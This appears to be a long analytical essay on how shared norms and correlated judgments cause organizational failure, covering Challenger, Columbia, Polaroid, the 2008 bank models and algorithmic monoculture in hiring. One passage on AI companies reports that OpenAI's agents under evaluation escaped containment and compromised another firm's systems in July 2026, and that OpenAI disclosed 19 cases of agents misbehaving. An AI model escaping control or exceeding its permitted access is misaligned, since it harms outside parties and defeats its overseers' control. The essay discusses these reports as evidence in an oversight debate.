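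The Rogers Commission was less charitable and criticized Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them. On the evening before the launch, one Marshall manager, Judson Lovingood, recommended alerting the head of the shuttle programme. Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle projects office, decided not to. NASA's structure made it easy to say nothing, but this was also Reinartz's choice. Mulloy later argued that the matter belonged at their level and that they had settled it there. The launch director and three other senior officials told the Commission that they had not known about Thiokol's objections.

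### Groupthink or a shared culture?

The dispute over groupthink is mainly about the evening before the launch. Thiokol's engineers recommended by teleconference against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that he was "appalled" but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, Thiokol's senior manager, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

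In *Groupthink and the space shuttle Challenger accident*, Esser and Lindoerfer (1989) coded statements in the Commission's report as evidence for or against the observable causes and consequences of groupthink. Statements supporting groupthink were twice as frequent as statements against it. This ratio rose during the 24 hours before the launch and then stayed high.

An inquiry into a disaster mostly collects things that went wrong, so a two-to-one ratio means little without a baseline, such as the same coding applied to an equally thorough inquiry into a launch that NASA postponed. Hardy testified that the discussion was much like many earlier ones about whether a shuttle was ready to fly. If he was right, some of those discussions might have scored just as high. Researchers still used the groupthink explanation after Vaughan's book. Dimitroff, Schmidt and Bond (2005), in *Organizational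 behavior and disaster*, blame groupthink, outside control of budgets and schedules, and poor quality management for the loss of both Challenger and a second shuttle, Columbia.

Vaughan argued that the engineers lost under rules they shared with the managers, and that nobody silenced them. Some of the testimony fits this well. When someone at the meeting asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he had to say he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also leaked. Boisjoly thought the decision was wrong, but he told the Commission that he had had his say and that managers were entitled to weigh an engineer's advice and then decide.

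Lund's testimony fits this account less well. He said that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but this time it was trying to prove that it was not. If NASA's rule was to fly only when someone had shown it was safe, the managers broke that rule that night. The Commission's simpler explanation was that Thiokol changed its mind to accommodate a major customer, which involves neither groupthink nor a shared culture.

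The most useful evidence for separating these explanations would be a record of what the silent participants privately believed before Challenger was lost. If they had doubts but hid them, or talked themselves out of them during the break, that would suggest groupthink. If they had sincerely regarded erosion as acceptable for years, that would support Vaughan's account. If they doubted the seals but feared losing the contract, that would support the Commission's. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching, but that some said later that they would have supported it. Testimony given after seven people had died cannot settle what they believed beforehand. *Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster* (Boisjoly, Curtis and Mellican, 1989) describes how he suffered for trying to set the record straight. His experience might well discourage other engineers, but it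 cannot explain the silence on the call because it came afterwards.

Vaughan's explanation fits the years from 1981 to 1985 much better than groupthink does. The people who accepted the damage, one flight at a time, worked in different organizations hundreds of miles apart and were hardly a close-knit group. It is less clear which explanation fits the evening before the launch. Lund said that Marshall's reaction made him wonder what he had missed, which looks like conformity, but Marshall was also his company's customer.

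### Columbia

Another way to test the two explanations is to see whether the problem continues after the people are replaced. If one close group caused it, it should end when the group does, but if the culture caused it, it could continue under new members. In February 2003, 17 years after Challenger, Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts, because a piece of foam from its external fuel tank had struck its wing during launch.

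The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA's decisions about foam repeated the pattern of its decisions about O-rings. The shuttle's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam that could hit the orbiter. Foam came off on flight after flight, but the shuttles returned, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance matter. During Columbia's last flight, engineers wanted pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. As before the Challenger accident, engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger before anyone would act. The Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organizational causes of that accident.

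A similar drift happened again many years later, which is good evidence for an organizational explanation. However, the Board's comparison of the accidents is not independent support for Vaughan, who largely wrote that chapter of the Board's report, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) also describes how the analogy between the accidents brought the theory into public policy. Investigators who start with an analogy are likely to notice similarities. Still, the history of foam strikes does not depend on who wrote the chapter.

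### Are AI companies drifting too?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the companies building the most advanced AI face the same conditions. They name four mechanisms. The first two are Vaughan's production pressure, since the companies are racing one another, and structural secrecy, since safety researchers' warnings may not reach the people who decide on releases. The third is false assurance from past success. When a model passes its tests and nothing terrible follows its release, this becomes an argument for releasing the next one. The fourth is weak independent oversight, since AI companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. Similarly, Boeing employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX airliner, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019.

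The comparison is plausible, but the paper's evidence for it is thin. Its three case studies (Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX) are all disasters, and Barkett and colleagues accept that these cases show how drift works, not how often it ends badly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found such drift in every industry examined, but this is unsurprising because the review collected studies that applied the idea of normalized deviance.

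Normalization of deviance also requires a standard to deviate from. NASA had one, since Thiokol had designed the joint expecting that hot gas would not touch the rings. Barkett and colleagues say that AI has no mature standard and that whatever companies do tends to become the norm. If so, much of what worries them is the lack of good standards, which is a different problem. Vaughan's idea applies most clearly when a company relaxes a commitment it has put in writing.

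Barkett and colleagues suggest a test along those lines. Researchers could collect every revision of the companies' safety policies and check what preceded each one. A learning company's revisions should follow new information about safety, whereas a drifting company's should follow events such as a rival's release and make the wording more permissive. They did not carry out this test, and the results could be hard to interpret, because a rival's release and new safety findings can arrive in the same month. They acknowledge that the resignations and policy changes they describe could also occur in organizations that are learning under difficult conditions.

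Their most dramatic evidence is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of containment and compromised another company's systems. OpenAI published a report on it in August. The incident shows that the danger is real, but not that OpenAI had come to accept it. Showing that would require evidence that staff had noticed earlier, smaller escapes and reclassified them as routine.

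By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Publishing them makes structural secrecy less of a worry, at least towards the outside world. Drift is still possible, since Thiokol and Marshall documented O-ring damage thoroughly and went on flying the shuttle. A long list of incidents could make the next one seem ordinary. It matters more whether OpenAI tightened its limits after each case or changed them so that the behavior counted as acceptable.

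OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra counts against the idea that the companies always drift towards release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI held the model back despite strong competition, whereas Marshall had a formal constraint in place in the summer of 1985 and waived it flight after flight. But OpenAI wrote the standard and judged the result itself, so outsiders would need to see whether later models had to meet the same standard.

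## When do strong shared norms stop helping an organization?

NASA got into trouble by relaxing its standards, but an organization can also get into trouble by keeping its norms after its circumstances have changed. Members find this hard to notice because the norms have usually worked well for years.

Shared norms save people from having to decide everything from scratch. Two nurses who have never met can hand over a patient in a few minutes because both expect the same questions in the same order. The patient gets much the same care whoever is on duty, and the nurses can give more attention to whatever is unusual about the case. If every ward used its own method, one might find a better way to do handovers, but details would get lost whenever a patient moved between wards.

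### Strong cultures in stable and volatile industries

In *The Strength of Corporate Culture and the Reliability of Firm Performance*, Sørensen (2002) asked whether firms with strong cultures get steadier financial results. He used data that John Kotter and James Heskett had collected on 207 large American firms. Outsiders had rated each firm on whether its managers often spoke of the company's way of doing things, whether it had published its values and pressed managers to follow them, and whether its policies outlasted individual chief executives.

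In stable industries, the results of firms with strong cultures varied less from year to year. This advantage disappeared in volatile industries. Sørensen argues that this is because a strong culture helps a firm refine what it already does but makes it slower to discover that it should do something else.

As Sørensen acknowledged, the ratings do not measure whether a firm's own employees agree with one another. A firm might also get a reputation for a distinctive culture because its results are steady. In *Parsing organizational culture*, Chatman, Caldwell and colleagues (2014) therefore surveyed insiders at 39 large American technology firms. These employees, who had graduated from three West Coast business schools, each described their firm with a Q-sort of 54 statements, such as "risk taking" and "being careful".

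Chatman and colleagues used this to take two separate measures in 2009. Consensus was how similarly a firm's employees sorted the whole set. The adaptability norm was how strongly they said the firm valued things like experimenting and moving fast over predictability and rules. The researchers then compared both measures with the firms' finances in 2012, controlling for firm size and 2009 results.

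Firms with more consensus did better where the adaptability norm was strong and worse where it was weak. The combined effect was statistically clear for net income and revenue but marginal for operating cash flow. This suggests people can agree firmly on a norm that makes them behave differently from one another. Chatman and colleagues cite the chipmaker Intel, whose norm of "constructive confrontation" required employees to argue.

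But net income and revenue were lowest at firms where the adaptability norm was strong but employees agreed about little else. Chatman and colleagues suspect that people at such firms treat arguments as political fights, though their test of this was exploratory.

They also checked whether success had produced the culture. Financial results from 2006 to 2008 predicted the combination of consensus and adaptability in only one of nine tests, so reverse causation looks unlikely. However, the formula for consensus tends to give higher scores to firms with more respondents, and firms that were hiring many West Coast business graduates may have been on the rise anyway. Kotrba (2012) tested a similar combination, consistency with adaptability, and found that it was associated with faster sales growth and a higher market value relative to book value, but a lower return on assets.

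### Three sources of rigidity

*Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), by the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, explains why organizations become rigid without assuming bad management. It argues that customers, investors and regulators favour organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. A hospital, for example, has to be able to show that its doctors followed accepted forms of treatment. To meet such demands, an organization has to keep working in much the same way, so it formalizes its goals and standardizes its routines, which also makes it hard to change.

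Kelly and Amburgey (1991) describe the theory as a chain of causes. Age and size strengthen standard routines, which increase inertia. Inertia makes an organization less likely to attempt a change to its core, and attempting one raises its risk of failure. On this view, rigid organizations are common because the flexible ones were less reliable and failed early. An organization whose norms no longer fit can therefore be in danger whether it changes or not.

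In a competency trap, an organization gets good results from an inferior method, practises it more, and so never gets enough practice with a better method to make switching worthwhile (Barbara Levitt and James March, *Organizational Learning*, 1988). Suppose a claims team handles 70 in 100 cases correctly with its usual method. With a new method, it would handle 90 correctly after a few months, but only 60 at first. A manager who tries the new method for a week will sensibly go back to the old one. By the next trial, extra practice may have raised the old method's score to 75, so the new one will look even worse.

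In *Core Capabilities and Core Rigidities*, Leonard-Barton (1992) studied 20 development projects in five companies. She found that the skills, technical systems, management systems and values that give a company its advantage can also hold back projects that need something different. When they did, she called them core rigidities. Values were the hardest of the four to change.

Polaroid, which sold its first instant camera in 1948, is a good example (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000, *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia*). Its managers came to believe that the company should sell cameras cheaply and make its money on film. They also believed that customers would always want a printed photograph. Both beliefs served the company well for decades.

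Polaroid saw digital technology coming early. It set up an electronic imaging group in 1981, and by 1989 was spending 42 percent of its research budget on digital imaging. By 1992 its engineers had a working prototype of a camera with more than a million pixels, a high resolution for the time. But a digital camera used no film, and senior managers kept asking where the continuing profit would come from. They preferred designs that combined a digital camera with instant prints. The company did not sell its high-resolution camera until 1996, when it had many competitors and little experience selling such products. By then it had a new chief executive from outside the company, but he too insisted that the business needed something customers would keep buying. Polaroid filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

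The engineers could disagree openly and had built a camera that reflected their view, so this was not groupthink in Janis's sense. It was not normalization of deviance either, because managers kept following a rule that had been right for film. As with Janis's fiascos, people study Polaroid knowing that it failed, so we cannot tell from this case how often such rules do harm. The company also carried heavy debts from fighting off a takeover in the late 1980s.

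### March's model of fast agreement

How quickly people adopt an organization's norms also matters, according to a simulation in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991). March used it to study the balance between trying new possibilities and refining known ones. The simulated world consists of 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. Each of the organization's 50 members starts with a random belief about each fact: 1, −1, or no opinion. The organization also has a code of official beliefs, which starts with no opinion on any fact.

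In each round two things happen:

1. Members learn from the code. Wherever a member disagrees with an opinion in the code, the member switches to the code's view with probability *p₁*. This is the speed of socialization.
2. The code learns from the members who are right about more facts than it is. If *k* more of these members disagree with the code on some fact than agree with it, the code switches to their view with probability 1 − (1 − *p₂*)ᵏ. With *p₂* at 0.5 and *k* at 3, for instance, it has an 87.5 percent chance of switching.

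Members in the simulation learn only from the code, never by checking facts directly. The code changes to match the beliefs of the best-informed members, including their mistakes. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs as the code, and those beliefs stop changing. March then counted how many of the 30 facts they had right.

Faster socialization brought agreement sooner but left the organization knowing less. Suppose the code has picked up a false belief and 17 of the 50 members hold the true one, about as many as would by chance. If *p₁* is 0.9, each of them has a 10 percent chance of resisting the code in any round. The chance that a given member still holds the true belief after three rounds is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so probably none of the 17 do. If *p₁* is 0.1, the chance is 0.9³, or 73 percent, and about 12 still hold it. The code can be corrected only if some members still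 disagree with it. March got by far the best results when members learned slowly from the code and the code learned quickly from them.

For any one member, however, learning quickly is the better choice, because the code is usually closer to the truth than the average member. When March mixed fast and slow learners, the organization ended up knowing more than one whose members all learned at the mixed group's average speed. Before the members all agreed, the slow learners contributed most of the improvement but the fast learners got most of the benefit, so nobody had a selfish reason to learn slowly.

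Staff turnover can have the same effect. When socialization was fast, moderate turnover improved the code, even though new recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced. Most of what veterans knew was already in the code, while recruits were occasionally right where the code was wrong. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds more realistic features to the simulation, also finds that a low level of turnover reduces the harm from strong socialization. March warned that turnover helps much less if the organization hires people who already agree with it. Polaroid's experience suggests that even a newcomer in the top job, with different experience, can adopt the old rule.

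March also modeled a changing world by giving each fact a 2 percent chance of flipping in every round, so about three facts changed every five rounds on average. Without turnover, the organization's code first became more accurate and then got steadily worse, until it was no better than chance. The organization had reached complete agreement, so changes in the world could no longer alter its beliefs. With 10 percent turnover per round, the code stayed moderately accurate.

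March's result follows from the assumptions of his model, not from observing any company. The most generous assumption is that the code is updated only from members whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. In a real organization, the person who disagrees with everyone may be wrong, and listening to every dissenter would take time and make the organization less reliable. The harshest assumption is that members can't learn from the world directly. A salesperson who loses three customers in a week learns something whatever the official view is. Still, the simulation shows how reaching agreement quickly can do damage by itself, and people who adopt the views of one AI model might lose useful variety in the same way.

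### Why separate organizations grow alike

An organization that hires from its competitors often gains no new ideas, because the competitors think the same way it does. In *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) describe how managers acting rationally make their organizations more alike as they try to change them. They call this institutional isomorphism and give three reasons for it. Organizations face coercive pressure from governments and others they depend on. They imitate one another, especially when they are unsure what works. They also hire professionals who learned the same methods in similar schools, which is a form of normative pressure.

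*Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells a case in which all three were at work. WNET in New York, the largest public television station in the United States, relied on government money. The Reagan administration had cut its funding, and the station was under pressure not to upset its critics in Washington. It had many small departments that ran themselves, and its consultants recommended a more top-down structure that would make it look modern. It ended up looking like any other broadcaster. DiMaggio and Powell compared consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees wherever he went, because the firms spread a few models of organization across the country.

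Organizations can benefit from this kind of similarity. *Structure! agency! (and other quarrels)* (Heugens and Lander, 2009) combined the results of many earlier studies and found that organizations that adopted common templates did better, both in reputation and in substance. It also found that the pressure to conform was weaker than the theory might suggest. The substantive benefit is less certain than this published result alone implies, because an earlier working paper, *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage* (Heugens and Lander, 2007), found that adopting the same policies as others improved only symbolic performance. These findings cover how well an organization does when it conforms, not what happens to a whole industry when the common template turns out to be wrong.

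### Banks' risk models before 2008

Shared norms stopped helping banks in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Many banks measured risk with value at risk, an estimate of how much a bank could lose under fairly normal conditions. A one-day value at risk of $10 million at the 99 percent level means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100, but it does not show how much more.

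The value-at-risk method spread in the ways DiMaggio and Powell described. JPMorgan published its version in 1994, which let others copy it. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, allowed banks to use their own value-at-risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, if the models met common requirements. Risk managers with similar training then ran the models.

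Banks also relied on the same outside source, the credit-rating agencies. The agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to many collateralized debt obligations, securities built from large pools of mortgages and other loans. The agencies assumed in their models that not too many borrowers in different places would default at once. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Standard & Poor's gave AAA-rated securities of this type a 0.12 percent chance of defaulting within five years. About 28 percent defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate. Banks that relied on the ratings shared their errors, like Kleinberg and Raghavan's two employers who buy the same ranking of applicants. UBS, one of the banks with the largest losses, told its shareholders in 2008 that its risk staff had relied on AAA ratings and on price data from years of rising house prices.

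Shared models can also make banks act together. The economist Avinash Persaud explained how in *Sending the Herd Off the Cliff Edge* (2000), years before the crisis. When prices become more volatile, every bank's measured risk rises. Banks that have reached their risk limits sell, which is prudent for each of them, but when they all sell, prices fall further and the models show still more risk.

The crisis is a precedent for separate firms sharing one blind spot, but it is hard to separate that blind spot from other causes. Banks earned large fees from these securities, and capital rules rewarded them for holding highly rated ones. Some bankers also had doubts and carried on. Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, told the Financial Times in July 2007 that as long as the music was playing, you had to get up and dance. That sounds more like pressure from competitors than a blind spot.

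Large banks did not all do equally badly. A shared model did the most harm where nobody checked it against anything else. *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), by the Senior Supervisors Group of banking regulators from five countries, compared large banks and found that those that had come through 2007 in better shape tended to use several measures of risk and to question credit ratings instead of accepting them.

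### Conditions under which norms do harm

An organization would like to know that its norms have stopped helping before it fails. It could look for the following conditions in advance.

| Condition | What to check | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The environment is changing quickly | Swings in the industry's sales or technology since the organization last revised its rules | Moderate. Sørensen found that the benefit of a strong culture disappeared, and March's simulation agrees, but no experiment has tested it on real firms. |
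| People agree on caution and predictability, not on experimenting | Whether employees describe the firm in the same way, and whether they say it values risk taking | Moderate to weak. Chatman and colleagues found the pattern in 39 firms in one industry, and Kotrba's results were mixed. |
| Newcomers conform fast and few people leave | How soon recruits give the same answers as veterans, and whether the organization hires people who already agree with it | Strong in simulations, but with little direct evidence from companies. |
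| Managers compare a new method's first results with an old method's practised ones | How long trials last, and whether the new method was still improving when they ended | Sound reasoning, supported mainly by case studies of firms that failed. |
| Competitors rely on the same method and react to it together | How many firms use the same model, rating or supplier, and whether each has an independent check | One major crisis with several other causes. Against it, Heugens and Lander found that conforming usually helps the individual organization. |

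## Why does it matter if many decision-makers make the same mistakes?

Before 2008, a bank that asked another bank about an AAA-rated security learned little if both relied on the same rating. A second opinion adds less the more its errors resemble those of the first, and a short formula gives the size of the reduction. The formula also helps determine when a group does better with one good shared model than with its members' separate judgments.

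### How much ten opinions are worth

Suppose *n* judges each estimate the same number, such as next year's inflation rate. The judges are unbiased, so their errors average zero over many questions. They are also equally accurate, so each judge's error has the same variance (average squared error), σ². The correlation between any two judges' errors is *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical.

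To find the variance of the judges' average, start with the sum of their errors. Each of the *n* judges contributes σ², and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of judges contributes *r*σ². Dividing the sum by *n* to get the average divides its variance by *n*²:

variance of the average = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] / *n*² = σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

If the judges were independent, *r* would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/*n*. So *n* correlated judges are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits this effective number to the statistician Leslie Kish. This number can never exceed 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.2, a thousand judges are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges,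 which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

Now suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1, and everyone could instead use one shared model whose error has a variance of 0.5.

| Source of the estimate | Correlation between judges | Variance of the error | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten judges | 0 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Average of ten judges | 0.2 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
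| One shared model | – | 0.50 | 2 |
| Average of ten judges | 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| Average of ten judges | 0.8 | 0.82 | 1.2 |

The ten judges are more accurate than the model if their errors have a correlation of 0.2 and less accurate if the correlation is 0.6. The break-even point is about 0.44. Above 0.5, the model would be more accurate than any number of judges. So whether a shared model makes a group's estimate worse depends on how correlated the members' errors already were. The formula also leaves out any bias that the judges share, which averaging cannot remove.

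When the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the judges beat the model only if someone averages their estimates. A person who acts on a single estimate is better off with the model, which cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.5. But shared errors can do harm even when nobody takes an average, because they add up. Suppose ten lenders of equal size each estimate next year's default rate. If they all switch to the model, each lender's estimate gets closer to the truth, but all ten are wrong in the same direction, and the variance of their summed errors rises from 28 to 50.

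### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for consulting many people on a yes-or-no question is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each member of a jury has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their votes are independent, the chance that the majority is right rises toward 100 percent as the jury grows. For example, if each juror is right 60 percent of the time, a majority is right about 65 percent of the time with three jurors, 75 percent with 11 and 98 percent with 101.

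Secret ballots do not make votes independent in the sense the theorem requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another still tend to be right or wrong together if they saw the same evidence or learned the same methods. Suppose the evidence is sound in 80 percent of trials, and each juror is then right 70 percent of the time. In the other 20 percent, a convincing witness lies, and each juror is right only 20 percent of the time. Overall, each juror is right 60 percent of the time. A huge jury would get nearly every sound case right, but it would get nearly every misleading one wrong, doing worse in those cases than a single juror. Its overall accuracy could therefore never rise above 80 percent.

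The average correlation between errors is not enough to predict how well a majority will do. Three jurors might all be right in 40 percent of cases, while in the other 60 percent only one of them is right, each equally often. Each juror is then right 60 percent of the time, and the correlation between their errors is only about 0.17, so by the formula they are equivalent to 2.25 independent judges. Yet the majority is right only 40 percent of the time, which is worse than picking one juror at random. Hossain and colleagues give a similar warning about their own figure of 3.5. They found that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of AI judges, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions get worse.

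### How a better ranking can lead to worse hiring

Competition can make a shared source harmful even when no one is averaging judgments. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, two firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list, which comes from either its own recruiters or a shared vendor. They proved that it can be rational for both firms to buy the vendor's more accurate ranking even though both would hire better people, on average, if neither did.

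For example, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, one of the standard ranking models Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a list's probability by a fixed factor. Suppose that factor is 0.5 for the recruiters and 0.46 for the vendor. Each recruiter then ranks the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the vendor does so 60 percent of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

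| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the vendor | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm hires better people by using the vendor, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore buy the ranking and get 1.236 each, though they would get 1.241 each if both kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

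The vendor's extra accuracy mostly helps whichever firm hires first. If both firms use the same list, the second firm has to take that list's second choice. With its own recruiters, it could often take their first choice, which is usually better. A less accurate rival also leaves better candidates behind. When both of these conditions hold, then for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a somewhat more accurate vendor that produces the paradox. Unlike a crop disease, this harm can occur without any unusual event.

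However, the loss is often tiny. In the example it is less than half a percent, and in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own example with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They also describe a case where the loss is about 4 percent, but the candidates' values in that case are centred on zero, which makes a small difference look larger as a percentage. If the vendor were much more accurate than the recruiters, both firms would gain by using it.

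The paradox also depends on the kind of mistakes in the rankings, so independence is often but not always valuable in hiring. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, a firm that hires second does as well with its rival's list as with an equally accurate list of its own. In a simulation with 15 candidates, where extreme errors were more common than under a bell curve, the second firm did better with its rival's list.

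### Many firms and the shape of the errors

With many firms, polyculture can have a much larger advantage. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which each applicant has a true value, and firms see that value plus a random error. Every firm makes offers to applicants who score above a common cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. Under monoculture, every firm uses the same score for an applicant. Under polyculture, each firm produces its own score, so an applicant needs only one score above the cutoff to get a job.

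Under polyculture, an applicant's best score decides the outcome, but with many firms, luck gives applicants little advantage over each other because nearly everyone gets lucky somewhere, and by about the same amount. If the errors follow a bell curve, the error in the highest of an applicant's 100 scores varies only about 0.43 times as much as the error in a single score. This variation keeps shrinking as the number of firms grows, until the market hires almost exactly the best applicants, even though the firms share no information.

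This result holds only if very large errors are rare. In a later paper, *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (2024), Peng and Garg found the opposite when errors are occasionally enormous. An applicant's best score then mostly reflects one wildly wrong evaluation, and with enough firms, polyculture does no better than hiring at random. A forged CV that fools one recruiter in a thousand can cause this kind of error, so it is risky to assume that errors in real evaluations follow a bell curve.

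The result also requires the firms' errors to be independent, because adding firms can offset only the errors they don't share. If every recruiter underrates people with foreign accents, an applicant with one will have a lower best score no matter how many firms there are.

Monoculture has both advantages and disadvantages for applicants. Peng and Garg assume a fixed number of jobs, so the same number of people find work under either system. Under monoculture, anyone who gets an offer gets one from every firm and can choose their favourite. But strong applicants are more likely to end up without a job, because every firm uses the same score, even when it is unluckily low. Sending more applications helps much more under polyculture, which favours people who can afford to send them. Peng and Garg report that college applicants who applied to 15 or more colleges were 2.5 times as likely to have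 attended a private high school.

### Are more people shut out?

The best-known moral objection to monoculture concerns the people whom the shared system misjudges. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that one employer with a silly rule, such as interviewing only people with purple shoelaces, does not wrong the people it turns away, because they can apply elsewhere. But suppose a vendor's training data includes a few graduates of Williams College who all happened to be bad employees. If most employers use that vendor's tool, good candidates from Williams may be unable to find work anywhere. Creel and Hellman call this systemic exclusion, and add that breaking up the vendor might not solve the problem, because its competitors may train their tools on the same data.

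*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) takes the objection further by arguing that a single test that controls access to most opportunities restricts people's lives too severely, even if it is accurate.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures the problem by dividing the share of people who fail with every decision-maker by the share who would fail everywhere if failures were independent. For example, if three employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of applicants, independence predicts that all three will wrongly reject the same 0.8 percent. If all three wrongly reject the same 4 percent, the ratio is 5. In the paper's experiments, training systems on the same data reliably raised the ratio, but building them on the same foundation model had mixed effects. A high ratio can also reflect applications that are hard for any system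 to judge.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that monoculture does not shut out more people when the number of jobs is fixed. (This is the same Raghavan who helped discover the hiring paradox.) Rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all, since the runner-up at one firm can be the top remaining candidate at the next. They give an example in which two firms, each with one job, choose among candidates A, B and C:

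- Under monoculture, there are six possible rankings. C is jobless in the two that put C last, or one-third of them.
- Under polyculture, each firm has its own ranking, so there are 36 possible pairs. C is jobless if the firm that goes first prefers A or B, and the other firm prefers the remaining one of those two to C. This happens in 12 pairs, which is again one-third.

The example treats every ranking as equally likely, as if nobody knew anything about the algorithms. Creel and Hellman worry about people whose particular bad luck persists, so equal risks at the outset do not fully answer their concern. Hedden and Raghavan respond that a decent algorithm changes its rankings as people gain experience and qualifications. They also note that polyculture can leave the same person jobless year after year.

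Their own example supports this point. If the rankings never change but the firms take turns going first, C still has a one-third chance of being jobless every year under monoculture. Under polyculture, the chance is 28 percent, because C is jobless whichever firm goes first in 10 of the 36 pairs of rankings. Polyculture reduces the risk a little, but much less than one might expect.

It is also unclear whether monoculture or a mixture of algorithms is worse for disadvantaged groups. If every available algorithm ranks the members of some group at the bottom, using only one guarantees that a group will suffer, whereas a mixture might spare every group. If no algorithm is that biased, monoculture cannot leave a whole group jobless, but a mixture still can by chance. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination is easier to find when all decision-makers use the same algorithm.

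The reply fails where there is no fixed number of places. Suppose two doctors each miss 10 percent of cases of a certain cancer, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that both miss it in a patient who sees them both is 1 percent. If both follow the advice of the same tool, which misses 5 percent of cases, each doctor misses half as many cases as before, but the chance that both miss the cancer rises to 5 percent. One patient's correct diagnosis doesn't take a place from another, so nobody gains from the extra failures. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that film awards work this way, since every jury can choose the same actor, and they leave medicine for future work. They count lending as similar to hiring because banks have a limited amount to lend. That is only roughly true, since banks can also lend less when their models rate more borrowers as risky.

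### Free choice, ensembles and exploration

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that the harm is limited when firms can choose their own sources of advice. They rely on *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026), which covers a general version of the hiring model with any number of firms and rankings. In any equilibrium, where no single firm could do better by switching sources, the total value of the people hired is at least half the highest total that firms could reach by coordinating their choices.

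The proof starts with the candidates firms would hire under the best coordinated plan. In an equilibrium, rivals that move earlier may hire some of them first. If the candidates taken by rivals account for at least half of the plan's value, the firms together have already hired at least that much value. Otherwise, more than half of the plan's value is still available, and firms could expect to get it by switching to the sources they would use under the plan. Since no firm can gain by switching, they must already be doing at least that well.

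This limit is only partly reassuring. Losing half the value would be a disaster, although Hedden and Raghavan expect the loss to be much smaller outside contrived cases. The proof also assumes that no hire is worth less than nothing. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that if some workers cost more than they produce, the total can go from positive to negative. The proof further assumes that the better of two candidates is at least as likely as the worse one to be ranked higher. If bias can make the wrong order twice as likely as the right one, the guarantee falls from half of the best total to a fifth. The best total is also only the best that firms could do with the sources they still have, so once they have dismissed their recruiters, the comparison no longer includes what those recruiters could have achieved.

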